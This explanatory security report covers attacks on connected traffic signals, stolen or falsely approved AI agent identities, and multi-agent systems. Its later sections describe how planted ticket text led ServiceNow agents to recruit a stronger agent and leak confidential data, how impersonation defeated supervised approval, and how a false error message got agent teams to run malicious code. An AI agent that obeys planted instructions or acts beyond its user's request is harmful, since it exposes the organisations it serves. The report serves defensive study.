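To build the imitation, the attacker watches normal traffic and records the four visible inputs and the phase the controller selects. A small neural network learns to predict the phase from those inputs. It was right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for a network that saw all 16 inputs. The attacker uses the imitation to work out which false queue lengths are most likely to change the decision, and sends those to the real controller. Attacks using the four-input network were nearly as effective as those using the 16-input one, producing waits of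 15.4 seconds at the lower limit and 27.2 at the higher, compared with 16.7 and 26.7.

According to Saleh and colleagues, the imitation lets the attacker choose who is delayed. The attacker can try to push the controller away from its preferred phase, which disrupts traffic generally, or towards phases that serve the attacker's own road. The attack using the imitation also needed false reports for only 77 per cent of decisions, while the simple rule sent them for every decision.

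The choice between the two aims may matter less than it seems. The study gives no separate results for them, and the simple rule also put nearly all the extra delay on the other roads, so an attacker could largely decide who waits by choosing which approach road to report from.

These results also weaken the case for one proposed defence. Huang and colleagues suggest adding small random changes to the signal timings, so that an attacker learns a less accurate imitation. This would make the signal somewhat less efficient every day and would not hinder an attacker who simply reports the longest queue.

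### One credential or many identities

Whether one car could carry out the Cologne attack depends on how the junction collects its data. If one device reports the queue for the whole approach, a single compromised credential is enough, because adding ten vehicles only requires reporting a larger number. If the junction counts individual vehicles' messages, each false vehicle needs its own identity, so adding ten vehicles in each of two lanes would take up to 20 identities. Saleh and colleagues allow for both arrangements and do not claim that one authenticated car can appear as ten.

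Both of Chen and colleagues' attacks on I-SIG need only one identity. In the first, one vehicle reported as arriving late is enough to keep the light green. In the second, I-SIG itself adds the other vehicles through its estimate.

If the controller counts identities, an attacker has reason to create false ("Sybil") ones, as Zolder's researchers did with bicycles. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026), a study of detecting false vehicles, describes one version in which a single car broadcasts messages from a coordinated cluster of invented vehicles to simulate congestion. In another, the attacker resends messages from real neighbours under forged identities, so the false vehicles move much like real traffic. *Resilience-by-design in Adaptive Multi-Agent Traffic Control Systems* (2020) simulated a coordinated attack on a network of signals, with false vehicles at every junction. Those controllers count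 the messages they receive, so every vehicle within radio range, real or false, can affect the signal timing.

Certificates should make such crowds harder to create, but the measures that protect drivers' privacy weaken this protection. Under the design by Brecht and colleagues, a car holds at least 20 certificates that are all valid during the same week, so a compromised car could use several at once to appear as several vehicles. Medam adds that attackers can clone valid credentials or use revoked ones before news of the revocation reaches every receiver.

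*SECMACE* (2017), a proposal for a vehicle certificate system, describes a general remedy in which the system issues certificates with validity periods that do not overlap, and secure hardware in the car signs only with the current one. The design also prevents a car from collecting overlapping sets from different issuing authorities, even without trusted hardware. None of these measures affects an attacker who uses one valid identity to report a false position.

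### Checking reports against the road

A junction can also test whether a report is plausible, though researchers disagree about how well a false car can be detected from the messages alone. Huang and colleagues note that a car with a very late arrival time has to appear to approach the junction unusually slowly. *Detection of malicious data in vehicular ad-hoc networks for traffic signal control* (2017) turned similar ideas into rules that check for impossible overtaking and for cars that do not react to the lights as drivers normally would, and that use neighbouring vehicles to confirm positions. In simulation, the combined rules correctly recognised the false data.

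Chen and colleagues doubt that a check can succeed if it relies only on data from the attacker, who can make the false car's movements look normal. Checking with neighbouring cars avoids this problem, unless they are false as well.

High detection rates can also reflect an easy test. *Change Point Models for Real-time Cyber Attack Detection in Connected Vehicle Environment* (Comert, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) reported accuracies of 98 to 100 per cent for statistical methods that look for sudden changes in data. In its false-information test, however, the car reported random positions within an area around one simulated road, and false reports of a vehicle jumping about are much easier to detect than false reports of one approaching slowly in its lane.

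Independent sensors are more promising. Chen and colleagues suggested using the wire loops that many junctions already have under the stop line, or adding cameras. *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2023) tested a camera-based detector against both I-SIG attacks in simulation. The detector's main difficulty is that traffic cameras cover about 100 metres, while the radio reaches about 300, and the attacks usually place the false car near the far end of the radio's range.

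The detector starts with the cars that the camera can confirm. Beyond the camera's view, it uses a standard model of how drivers follow the car in front to estimate where the next car should be. It then picks the five cars whose reports differ most from these estimates and reruns I-SIG's calculation without each of them in turn. If leaving out a car reduces the total delay by enough, the detector flags that car's report as false.

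Shen and colleagues' detector caught at least 95 per cent of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 7 per cent, and it made no errors when every car was equipped to broadcast. It was weaker when few cars were equipped. With 25 per cent equipped, lowering the false alarm rate to 5 per cent reduced detection to 85.6 per cent, and with no false alarms the detector caught no attacks.

A false alarm rate of 7 per cent is high for daily use. The simulated junction made roughly 60 to 125 plans an hour, which would mean four to nine false alarms an hour. Ordinary driving causes some of them. If an honest driver stops in an empty lane to cut into the queue beside it, I-SIG treats the lane as full, just as it does under attack. Shen and colleagues recommend combining evidence from several plans, which is sensible if the penalty is losing a driver's certificate.

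The detector's speed is less of a problem. It needed about 15 seconds on a small, cheap computer, plus six seconds of further camera images to find cars that do not broadcast. I-SIG may act on a false report during that time, but the severe jams took about 18 minutes to develop.

The tests did not include an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to evade it. The false car usually had to be more than 18 metres from its expected position to cause a large delay. An attacker who stayed closer would probably be harder to catch but do less damage. Saleh and colleagues propose similar checks for learned controllers, including a limit on how fast a reported queue can grow, and want researchers to test them against attackers who adapt. An attacker who added false vehicles gradually might stay within that limit.

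Checks on individual messages also miss indirect effects. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation framework with 76 types of attack that tracks how vehicles respond to false messages and to one another. In one recorded sequence, a car reacted to a false message and then truthfully broadcast its new movement, and that broadcast influenced another car. A camera would have confirmed the broadcast, because the first car really had moved as it reported.

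## Stolen and falsely approved agent identities in company systems

A website can often identify a visiting AI agent only by the name the visitor gives. The systems that hold a company's email and customer records require an access token, which an outside agent gets only after someone at the company approves the connection. Criminals have already copied agents' names and stolen one agent's tokens, and in 2026 researchers showed how an attacker could get a false agent approved.

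### A name that anyone can give

A request to a website normally includes a line naming the software that sent it, such as a browser. The sending software supplies this line, so any program can use another program's name. Website operators still use the line to sort visitors, because many want to block unknown bots without also blocking a customer's shopping agent.

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in October 2026, attackers using the name of a widely used consumer AI agent visited an online marketplace 414,210 times in one week. Every visit went to the sign-in page, where the attackers tried stolen usernames and passwords in bulk, a technique called credential stuffing.

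The figures come from Cequence, which sells protection against such traffic. This one site received about 1.5 times as many false visits that week as all the genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries. A single program can send hundreds of thousands of requests, and Cequence sees only part of the web's traffic, so this does not mean that most agents on the web are false.

The borrowed name could at most get the attackers past a filter. They still needed a working password to enter an account, and every visit ended in an error.

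TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* reports an argument from Radware, another security vendor, that agents' names became more useful to attackers once agents began to buy things. Radware says website operators used to assume that legitimate bots only read pages, so they could be suspicious of any bot that submitted a form. An agent has to submit forms to book a hotel, and a site that allows this may also admit an impostor using the agent's name. Radware adds that agents prove their identity in different ways, so an attacker can impersonate whichever agent has the weakest check.

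Among the established agents that Cequence tracked, the share of visits involving an action such as signing in, booking or buying rose from 1.4 per cent in May 2026 to 13 per cent in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*. Between mid-May and mid-November, Cequence also blocked 37,917 visits in which bots used agents' names while searching for configuration files, keys and administrators' control pages. These visits rose from fewer than 30 a day in May to a peak of about 1,450 a day in October. Of the visits made under the names of agents from the AI search company Perplexity, 63 per cent were searches of this kind. Cequence cautioned that any bot can use the name, so the figure does not implicate Perplexity.

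Genuine agents can also pass for people. In September 2026, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, new automated traffic began reaching a telecoms company's websites. It grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000 within three weeks. The software signed in, completed a second identity check, reviewed bills and added devices to shopping baskets, but its requests identified it as an ordinary desktop browser.

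The traffic stood out after a browser update. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but this traffic went from almost none to around 98 per cent in about 48 hours, as if one operator had updated a fleet of browsers. The evidence that the traffic came from the new agent is therefore indirect, though the timing fits well. Cequence's system classified more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

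A rule based on the names visitors give would have failed at both companies. It could have admitted the password thieves as a shopping agent, and it would have treated the real agent as a person. Cequence recommends judging visitors by what they do, and it sells a service that does this. The marketplace attack supports the advice, since no real shopping agent would visit only the sign-in page and fail every time. Newer standards for agent identity also let an agent sign its requests cryptographically, but that helps only at sites that check the signature.

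### How an access token replaces a password

Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, makes software for sales teams. Drift is more useful if it can access a company's customer records, which many firms keep in Salesforce, a separate cloud service.

OAuth, a common standard for connecting online services, lets a firm give Drift limited, revocable access to Salesforce without sharing an employee's password. With the password, Drift could do everything that employee can, and the firm would have to change the password to stop it. Under OAuth, an administrator signs in to Salesforce directly, with a password and usually a code from a phone. Salesforce then shows a page that names the application and lists the permissions it requests. If the administrator approves, a step called consent, Salesforce issues Drift tokens that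 carry only those permissions.

Drift receives two kinds of token. It sends an access token, which expires fairly soon, with each request. Whenever that token expires, Drift uses a longer-lasting refresh token to get a new access token, so nobody has to sign in again. The firm can end Drift's access at any time by revoking the tokens, without changing anyone's password.

After this sign-in, Salesforce checks only the token, as the payment service did with the invoice agent. A thief who copies the token can therefore rely on checks the administrator passed months earlier. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) notes that such tokens can give persistent access without the thief having to steal a password or get past the second identity check.

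### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025 an attacker used tokens stolen from Drift to take data from many companies. Salesloft's notices on its *Trust Center* trace the intrusion to 22 March 2025. From March to June, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and used it to download code, add a guest user and set up automated workflows. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the attacker had also searched for secrets such as passwords and keys.

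The attacker then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services environment and obtained the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems. In September 2025, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account. Mandiant later reported that the attacker used Salesloft's personal access tokens for GitHub, but did not explain how the attacker got them.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is Google's account of what followed. Between 8 and 18 August, the attacker queried customers' Salesforce databases for customer accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, and exported large volumes of data. The user records included names, email addresses, phone numbers and job titles.

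The attacker mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, they searched it for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases sometimes contain passwords or keys because people paste them in when asking for technical help. A token that only allowed an attacker to read sales records could therefore help them get into systems that Drift never had permission to enter.

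Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Salesloft at first believed customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift Email. The attacker had used these on 9 August to read email in what Google called a very small number of accounts, and could reach only accounts connected to Drift. Google revoked the email tokens, and Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September.

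Neither company's report gives the number of affected organisations. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 that might have been affected. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, The Hacker News reported after Salesloft published an update on its investigation. The true total probably lies between these figures, since a company can lose data without announcing it and an exposed token does not prove that data was stolen.

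The damage also varied between victims. Palo Alto Networks' *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025) describes the data taken from the security company as mostly business contacts, internal sales records and basic case data. Elastic, a software company, found one exposed email account but no effect on its Salesforce records.

### Why the thief looked like Drift

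The customers' systems treated the attacker as a trusted application because every item they checked was genuine. Salesforce had issued the token, an administrator had approved it, and it carried permission to read the records. The attacker used this stolen token to impersonate the chat agent and did not need to interact with it. The agent's language model played no part, so no improvement in its resistance to planted instructions would have prevented the attack.

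There were still signs that the requests had not come from Drift. Salesloft told customers that Drift's traffic should come only from a published list of internet addresses and that any successful connection from elsewhere was suspect. Larsen and colleagues traced the requests to rented servers and to Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses. The attacker deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived.

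A firm that had set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from Drift's IP addresses should therefore have been able to stop these thefts. Clari, now combined with Salesloft, recommends this precaution for its own connections to Salesforce. The precaution would not stop queries sent from inside Drift's cloud environment, which the attacker had also entered.

### Microsoft's blueprints for agents

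Stealing Drift's tokens took months of work inside a supplier's systems. An attacker could avoid that work by persuading a company to issue new tokens to an agent the attacker controls. Researchers have tested this approach on Microsoft Entra ID, a directory service that records a company's users and applications, signs them in and issues their tokens. Each organisation has its own directory, called a tenant.

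Microsoft extended this service to AI agents under the name Entra Agent ID. *Entra Agent ID* (2026), a technical account by Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a monitoring company, explains its parts. A developer first creates a blueprint, a template that holds the agent's name, basic settings and the credential that proves its identity. When another organisation adopts the agent, Entra creates a blueprint principal to represent the blueprint in that organisation's tenant. The blueprint principal can then create agent identities, the accounts that individual agents use.

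A supplier might sell an agent that arranges meetings. Its blueprint stays in the supplier's tenant. Each customer's tenant has one blueprint principal and could have separate agent identities for the sales, legal and personnel departments, each with its own permissions. An ordinary application has only one identity in each tenant, but a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each, so a supplier with ten customers could have up to 2,500 agents that depend on the same blueprint.

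Only the blueprint can hold a credential. To act as the legal department's agent, the supplier's software presents the blueprint's credential and names the agent it wants to use. Microsoft returns an intermediate token, which the software exchanges for one with that agent's permissions. This design prevents an intruder in the customer's tenant from adding a new password to an individual agent, but anyone who gets the blueprint's credential can act as every agent made from it.

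Agents can also inherit permissions from their blueprint, so administrators don't have to approve the same permissions for each agent. The security firm Compass Security (2026) found that the supplier must set the blueprint to let agents inherit a permission, and the customer must have granted that permission to the blueprint principal. If the blueprint lets agents inherit every permission and an administrator grants the principal permission to read the details of all groups, every agent under that blueprint can read them.

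### BluePhishing: approval for a false agent

*BluePhishing* (2026), published on 7 November by Proofpoint, another security company, shows how an attacker could abuse this design. Proofpoint points out that Microsoft's agent identities closely follow the older model for applications and can be abused in many of the same ways. Criminals already use false applications in this way. Tech Newsday's *Non-admin consent in Entra ID opens door to email compromise* (2026) describes attackers who use plausible applications, some branded like ChatGPT, to get permission to read an employee's mailbox without stealing a password.

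In BluePhishing, the attacker creates a blueprint in their own tenant and sends the target a link to approve it. According to ilsoftware.it's *BluePhishing, il phishing cambia bersaglio*, once an employee or administrator approves the request, Entra creates a blueprint principal in the victim's tenant and gives it permission to create agents. The attacker uses the blueprint's credential, which they still hold, to create an agent there. The agent inherits the permissions the victim approved, and the attacker can get tokens for it and make requests through Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's mail, files and directory.

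The victim never reveals a password and may see nothing suspicious. In Compass Security's version of the attack, the link led to Microsoft's real sign-in service and the victim's approval was genuine, but the attacker owned the agent.

The permission to create agents is particularly useful to an attacker because the victim does not have to grant it. Compass Security found it in every token for a blueprint principal, even when neither the administrators' portal nor Microsoft Graph showed any consent to it. The attacker must name a real user in the victim's organisation as the new agent's sponsor, but this is a weak safeguard. The attacker needs only a valid username, and sponsors had almost no technical control over the agents in Compass Security's tests.

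Administrators may also struggle to see what the false agent can do. An inherited permission does not appear on the agent's own record because it takes effect only when Entra issues a token, as Semperis, a directory security company, also explains. Sources differ on how well hidden these permissions are. Compass Security says an administrator can work them out by comparing the blueprint's settings with the permissions granted to the blueprint principal. According to ilsoftware.it, Proofpoint's tests found some that appeared in neither the portal nor Microsoft Graph, so they could be found only by examining the tokens in use.

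Sources also differ on which permissions an agent can inherit. Datadog describes agents inheriting delegated permissions, which let them act on behalf of a user. Compass Security's test agent also inherited an application permission, which let it act on its own. An attacker would much prefer an application permission because it works when no employee is signed in.

Microsoft prevents agents from holding some of the most powerful roles and permissions. When Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent, Entra blocked 97. Six of those it allowed were dangerous enough to threaten the whole tenant. One let the agent add credentials to the company's existing applications, so an attacker who controlled the agent could act as those applications too. The tests took about two weeks and left out Conditional Access, Microsoft's system of rules about when a sign-in may succeed. Microsoft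 may have changed some of this behaviour since.

### A demonstration and a real campaign

BluePhishing is a proof of concept. According to ilsoftware.it, Proofpoint did not report an observed campaign, although the title of Fadilpašić (2026), *New 'BluePhishing' scam sees criminals spoof AI agents*, suggests that criminals were already using it. The idea was not entirely new, since Compass Security had published a test of the same kind of attack in June.

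Microsoft does not appear to have responded publicly to BluePhishing. It did respond to CoPhish, an earlier technique in which Datadog used an agent built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio to lead people to a consent page. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked*, Microsoft classed CoPhish as social engineering, which depends on deceiving a person, and promised to work on the problem. Techzine reports that since 2020 organisations have been able to stop ordinary users from approving unverified outside applications, though administrators can still approve them.

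This makes the administrator's judgement the main safeguard against the most damaging version of BluePhishing. It is unclear whether many administrators would approve an unknown agent with wide permissions. The demonstrations do not test this, because they start after the victim has clicked.

An attack campaign in November 2026 shows that people approve false requests on genuine Microsoft pages, at least when the request looks routine. Help Net Security's *Hackers plant rogue devices in Microsoft Entra ID across 305 organizations* (2026) reports findings by the security company Huntress. The attackers sent what looked like a protected confidentiality agreement and asked each victim to enter a code on Microsoft's own website. The code belonged to a sign-in that the attackers had started, so Microsoft sent the resulting tokens to the attackers. A program then used the tokens to register a fake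 Windows device in the victim's organisation.

Huntress counted 468 such devices, linked to 326 users. The attackers used them to access email and stored files. The attackers did not register AI agents and needed only an ordinary employee's approval, so the campaign does not show how often BluePhishing would succeed. It does show that attackers can automate the steps after approval and repeat them across hundreds of organisations. In the organisations where Huntress could see alerts from Microsoft's security software, the software raised an incident for only 25 of 47 victims.

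### One blueprint, two organisations

An honest supplier's agent can become dangerous after a company has approved it. Datadog Security Labs demonstrated this on 18 June 2026 with a staged attack on two Entra tenants, a parent company's and its subsidiary's. The parent had made a blueprint for personnel agents, and the subsidiary had used it to create an agent that helped staff locked out of their accounts. This agent had permission to look up users and issue temporary passes.

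In the scenario, the attacker has already taken over an account at the parent company that can manage agents, and uses it to add a second credential to the blueprint. The parent's tenant contains no agents made from that blueprint, but the attacker finds the subsidiary's internet domain through a guest account in the user list, then gets the matching tenant number from Microsoft's public sign-in information. The new credential works immediately in the subsidiary's tenant because the agent there depends on the parent's blueprint.

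The attacker then finds the helpdesk agent, gets a token for it and issues a temporary pass for the subsidiary's most powerful administrator account. This pass replaces both the password and the second identity check. The attacker signs in and controls the whole tenant.

In Compass Security's tests, Entra did not let an agent hold the top administrator role. Datadog's agent did not have that role either, but it had a narrower permission, reasonable for a helpdesk, that was enough to take over an account with the role. A list of forbidden roles therefore gives limited protection if an agent can reset the access of people who hold them.

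The subsidiary could not have protected the blueprint's credential, because the parent company controlled it. The subsidiary could only have refused the agent such a powerful permission or watched the agent's behaviour. Drift's many customers were in much the same position, except that the attacker had to steal the tokens Drift held for them. With a shared blueprint, one added credential is enough for every organisation that uses it.

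### What each method exposes, and for how long

| Method | What the attacker can read | How long the access lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed agent name (real attack) | Pages open to that agent; private accounts only with a working password | Until the site recognises the false traffic |
| Stolen Drift tokens (real attack) | Customer, sales and support records; a few mailboxes | Salesforce thefts from 8 to 18 August 2025; tokens revoked on 20 August |
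| BluePhishing (demonstration) | Whatever the victim approved for the agent | Until the organisation withdraws the approval |
| Control of a shared blueprint (demonstration) | Whatever any of its agents can reach, in every tenant that uses it | About an hour per token, but the added credential was valid until August 2027 |

Short-lived access tokens give little protection in the last two cases. Datadog's tokens expired after about an hour, but the attacker had set the added credential to last about 15 months and could use it to get new tokens throughout that time. The temporary pass lasted eight hours, long enough for an administrator to create another way back in.

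Changing an employee's password, the usual response to a break-in, would not remove a false agent, because the agent uses the blueprint's credential. Huntress found that the false devices' tokens also kept working after victims changed their passwords, and organisations had to delete the devices. If administrators deleted a single false agent, the blueprint principal could create another. They would have to recognise that the agents belonged together and then remove the blueprint principal. Proofpoint suggests searching the logs for the blueprint's identifier, which links all the agents made from it.

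Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke the Salesforce tokens centrally, which made one part of the task easier for Drift's customers. But Drift also used API keys, which serve a similar purpose to tokens, and customers who managed these had to cancel them individually. Drift's customers also had to search their own support records for any password or key the attacker might have found, since each would keep working until somebody changed it.

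## Agents that take instructions from other agents

An AI agent that receives a job from another agent needs to know that the sender is genuine and that someone with the authority to order the job wanted it done. Many systems check neither properly. In 2025 the security company AppOmni found two ways to exploit this weakness in the products of ServiceNow, whose software large companies use for internal services such as IT support. In one, an outsider could pass as an administrator and give an agent orders. In the other, text in a support ticket led an agent with few tools to get help from an agent with more.

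### How one agent hands work to another

Developers split a large job among several agents so that each can have its own instructions and tools. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, breaks the user's request into steps, gives each step to a specialist agent and reads the result before choosing the next step. In other designs, the agents take turns in a fixed order, or each one picks which agent goes next.

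Within a single product, the developer can list the specialists in advance. Agents from different companies need a common way to find each other. The best-known is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025. The first stable version followed in March 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations support the protocol. Huawei uses it to let its phone assistant pass tasks to agents inside apps.

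*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for developers, describes a planning agent that needs a driving route from another company's agent. The planner first downloads the other agent's card, a file usually kept at a standard address on the company's website. The card describes the agent and its skills, and gives the address for requests and the method of authentication. It describes the skills only with names, labels and examples that have no agreed meaning, so a language model often has to judge whether the agent suits the job.

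The planner then sends a message asking for the route. The receiving agent usually opens a numbered task, reports when it is working or needs more information, and returns the route. By design, A2A doesn't show the planner which model or tools the other agent used. A separate standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), covers how an agent connects to its own tools.

If the receiving agent needs a credential or a person's approval to continue, it pauses the task and asks the planner, which may pass the question up to whoever gave it the job. Ghumare notes that the pause does not itself authorise anything, and that credentials should be sent by a separate route because every agent in the chain could read a credential sent through it.

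### Where the receiver relies on trust

The card is the first weak point. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares it to a business card, since anyone can print one that says "doctor". Ghumare describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the attacker. An attacker can also plant instructions in the card's description, and these enter the planner's model when the planner reads the card. Publishers can now sign their cards to reveal such changes, but the client still has to decide whether to trust the publisher. Lin points out in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (2026) that a card doesn't settle what its agent is allowed to do.

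*Security of Internet of Agents*, a survey by Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), describes an attacker who poses as a coordinator to issue commands or change how agents divide their work. An attacker could also register thousands of false agents to outvote the real ones. Wang, Pan and colleagues offer these attacks as illustrations and did not test them.

A specialist agent's reply can also mislead the orchestrator, which generally accepts the specialist's account of what happened, even if the specialist copied it from a stranger's web page.

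A digital signature would expose some of these deceptions and miss others:

| Deception | What happens | Would the sender's signature expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| False peer | An outsider poses as a trusted agent | Yes, if the receiver knows the real agent's key and the attacker has not stolen it |
| Compromised peer | The real agent sends a harmful message because someone has altered or misled it | No, because the real agent signs the message |
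| False claim of authority | A message names an administrator who never approved the request | No, unless the administrator has to sign the approval too |

A signature also doesn't expose an agent whose owner is dishonest from the start. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains access by stating a legitimate purpose and then searches for sensitive information. The agent's signature would be valid throughout, though it would help investigators trace the owner later.

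### An email address as proof of identity

ServiceNow's customers often let employees order equipment or report faults through a chatbot called Virtual Agent, which follows fixed workflows. A newer product, Now Assist, adds AI agents that plan their own steps and use tools.

Companies can connect Virtual Agent to an outside service such as Slack, so that employees don't have to sign in to ServiceNow. Each connection can have a secret, which works like a password and shows that a message comes from an approved service. A process called account linking then matches the person who wrote the message to a ServiceNow account, and everything that person asks for runs with that account's permissions.

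When ServiceNow began to accept requests from outside AI agents, it reused this arrangement. AppOmni found two faults in the new connections. ServiceNow had shipped them with the same unchanging secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could send messages to any customer whose connections were active. ServiceNow also linked messages to user accounts by email address alone. If a message contained an administrator's address, ServiceNow treated the conversation as the administrator's without asking for a password or a code from a phone.

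The shared secret let an outsider pass as a trusted agent, and the email address in the message was a false claim. Replacing the secret with a separate signing key for each outside agent would have stopped the outsider, but a genuine outside agent that had been compromised could still have named any employee.

AppOmni considered the two faults a fairly small risk by themselves. An attacker could at best write to a human support worker in an administrator's name and ask for a new account. The reply would go to an address set in advance, where the attacker could not read it.

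### From a false user to a working agent

ServiceNow had built an A2A interface that outside agents could use only with a ServiceNow account. Software behind the interface converted each request into Virtual Agent's format and placed it in Virtual Agent's queue. Aaron Costello, who led the research at AppOmni, found that an attacker could bypass the interface's sign-in check and start an AI agent by sending a suitably formatted message directly to Virtual Agent.

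Costello found that any active agent would run if the user had the necessary permissions, and in this attack the platform treated the attacker as whichever user they claimed to be. People who knew the platform had generally believed that, outside testing, an agent could run only in a chat channel where a customer had deployed it.

ServiceNow also supplied example agents, including a Record Management agent with a tool that could create a record in any table of a customer's database. One of these tables holds user accounts, and another holds the roles assigned to each user. In a demonstration on a ServiceNow installation, Costello posed as an administrator and told the agent to create an account and give it the administrator role. Costello then set a new password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and signed in with full control.

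The agent asked for confirmation because its tool ran in supervised mode, which requires the user to approve each action. Costello could not see the question but knew when to expect it, and sent a short approval a few seconds later, again in the administrator's name. The agent accepted it, and accepted another when it asked about the role. Supervision failed because it depended on the identity check that the attacker had already passed.

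This attack combined impersonation with tool misuse. The false identity made the order appear authorized, and the agent carried it out with its normal tool. The request did not have to confuse the language model, because administrators are entitled to create accounts.

AppOmni argues that the attacker could have used a new account even at a company that allows sign-in only through a central company login, by first telling the agent to switch on direct login. The attacker could also have reached the data without an account by having the agent create an open interface to it.

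### What ServiceNow fixed, and what it could rule out

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow changed the shared credentials and removed the Record Management agent. The flaw was publicly disclosed on 12 January 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the flaw's entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. In the entry, ServiceNow states that it updated its hosted systems in October and supplied updates to customers who run their own. The entry describes impersonation but classifies the weakness as execution with unnecessary privileges, so here too a single category covers only half of the attack.

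No source reports a real attack. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* reports that the company said it had no evidence of exploitation before the fix. ServiceNow's advisory, which Red Hot Cyber quotes, also mentions no known exploitation against customers. In the MITRE entry, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none" on 14 January 2026. All three statements date from around the time of disclosure. An earlier attack might have been hard to recognise, because the platform handled each request under the impersonated user's identity.

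The demonstration showed that someone with no account could take over a ServiceNow customer's system. AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow agents, called the flaw the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date, but gave no comparison to support the ranking.

Customers can build their own connections and equally powerful agents, so removing one agent and changing one secret does not prevent the same mistake elsewhere. AppOmni recommends a second identity check whenever a connection links an outside user to an account, which would have stopped this attack before it reached an agent. Customers must select this check in the settings and also make sure that the script linking the accounts carries it out. AppOmni also advises customers to review new agents before use and switch off idle ones, because an attacker can use an active agent even if no employee has used it for months.

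### A weak agent that recruits a stronger one

In November 2025, The Hacker News reported an earlier finding by Costello, in which the attacker was an ordinary ServiceNow user and did not impersonate anyone. This user could create support tickets but could not read other people's.

Now Assist agents can find one another when a task exceeds their own abilities. AppOmni traces this to three default settings: both language models that customers could choose at the time supported agent discovery, agents published to the same chat channel automatically joined one team, and each became "discoverable" to the others. When an agent could not do a task, an orchestrator searched the team for one that could. Many administrators did not know that their agents formed a team.

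In the test, the low-privilege user wrote instructions in the description of a new ticket for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the text of a second, confidential ticket into the new one, and to look for help from other agents if it could not do this itself. An administrator later asked an agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent could only read and summarise tickets, so the orchestrator brought in the Record Management agent, which could also change them. The Record Management agent copied the confidential text into the new ticket, where the low-privilege user could read it.

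ServiceNow's access rules would have stopped the attacker from opening the confidential ticket directly, but they did not stop the agents, which by default ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the conversation. The agents carried out the attacker's instruction with the administrator's authority, much as the compiler in Hardy's story carried out the user's instruction under its own licence. The "weak" agent already had the permissions it needed but lacked the tools, which it gained by recruiting another agent.

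In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outsider. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. These were all demonstrations, and AppOmni does not report any attacks on customers.

ServiceNow confirmed that the agents had behaved as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News that this was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". So no patch was due, and customers had to change the settings themselves.

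Supervised mode is more useful here than it was against the false administrator, because a real administrator who asked only for a ticket's category would see a request to copy another ticket into that one and could refuse. AppOmni says the attack works only when the tools run without human approval. It also recommends small teams whose agents have only the tools for one kind of task. Planted text could still mislead an agent in such a team, but the orchestrator would have no powerful agent to call on.

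### A false error message

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (March 2025) tested whether planted text could redirect teams of agents in three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They used four models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the simplest version, a user asks the team to show the contents of a file. The file contains a program and a false error message saying that the file will open only if someone runs it. The file-reading agent passes this "error" to the orchestrator, which asks another agent to run the file in order to complete the user's request. The program would give the attacker remote control of the computer. In the laboratory, the researchers changed the agent that runs code so that it recorded the attempt and stopped.

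They also tried a web version, in which a page first leads the team to download the file. They ran each combination of framework, orchestrator and model 60 times, varying the user's wording and the style of the false error. With GPT-4o, the web attack succeeded in 58 to 90 per cent of runs, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. When the researchers directly asked GPT-4o teams to run malicious code, none did.

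| Team | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a written task record | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without one | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, agents in fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The study gives average success rates of 45 to 64 per cent for these web results. The averages for most of the teams are too low, since the simple means of the rates in the table range from about 49 to 77 per cent.

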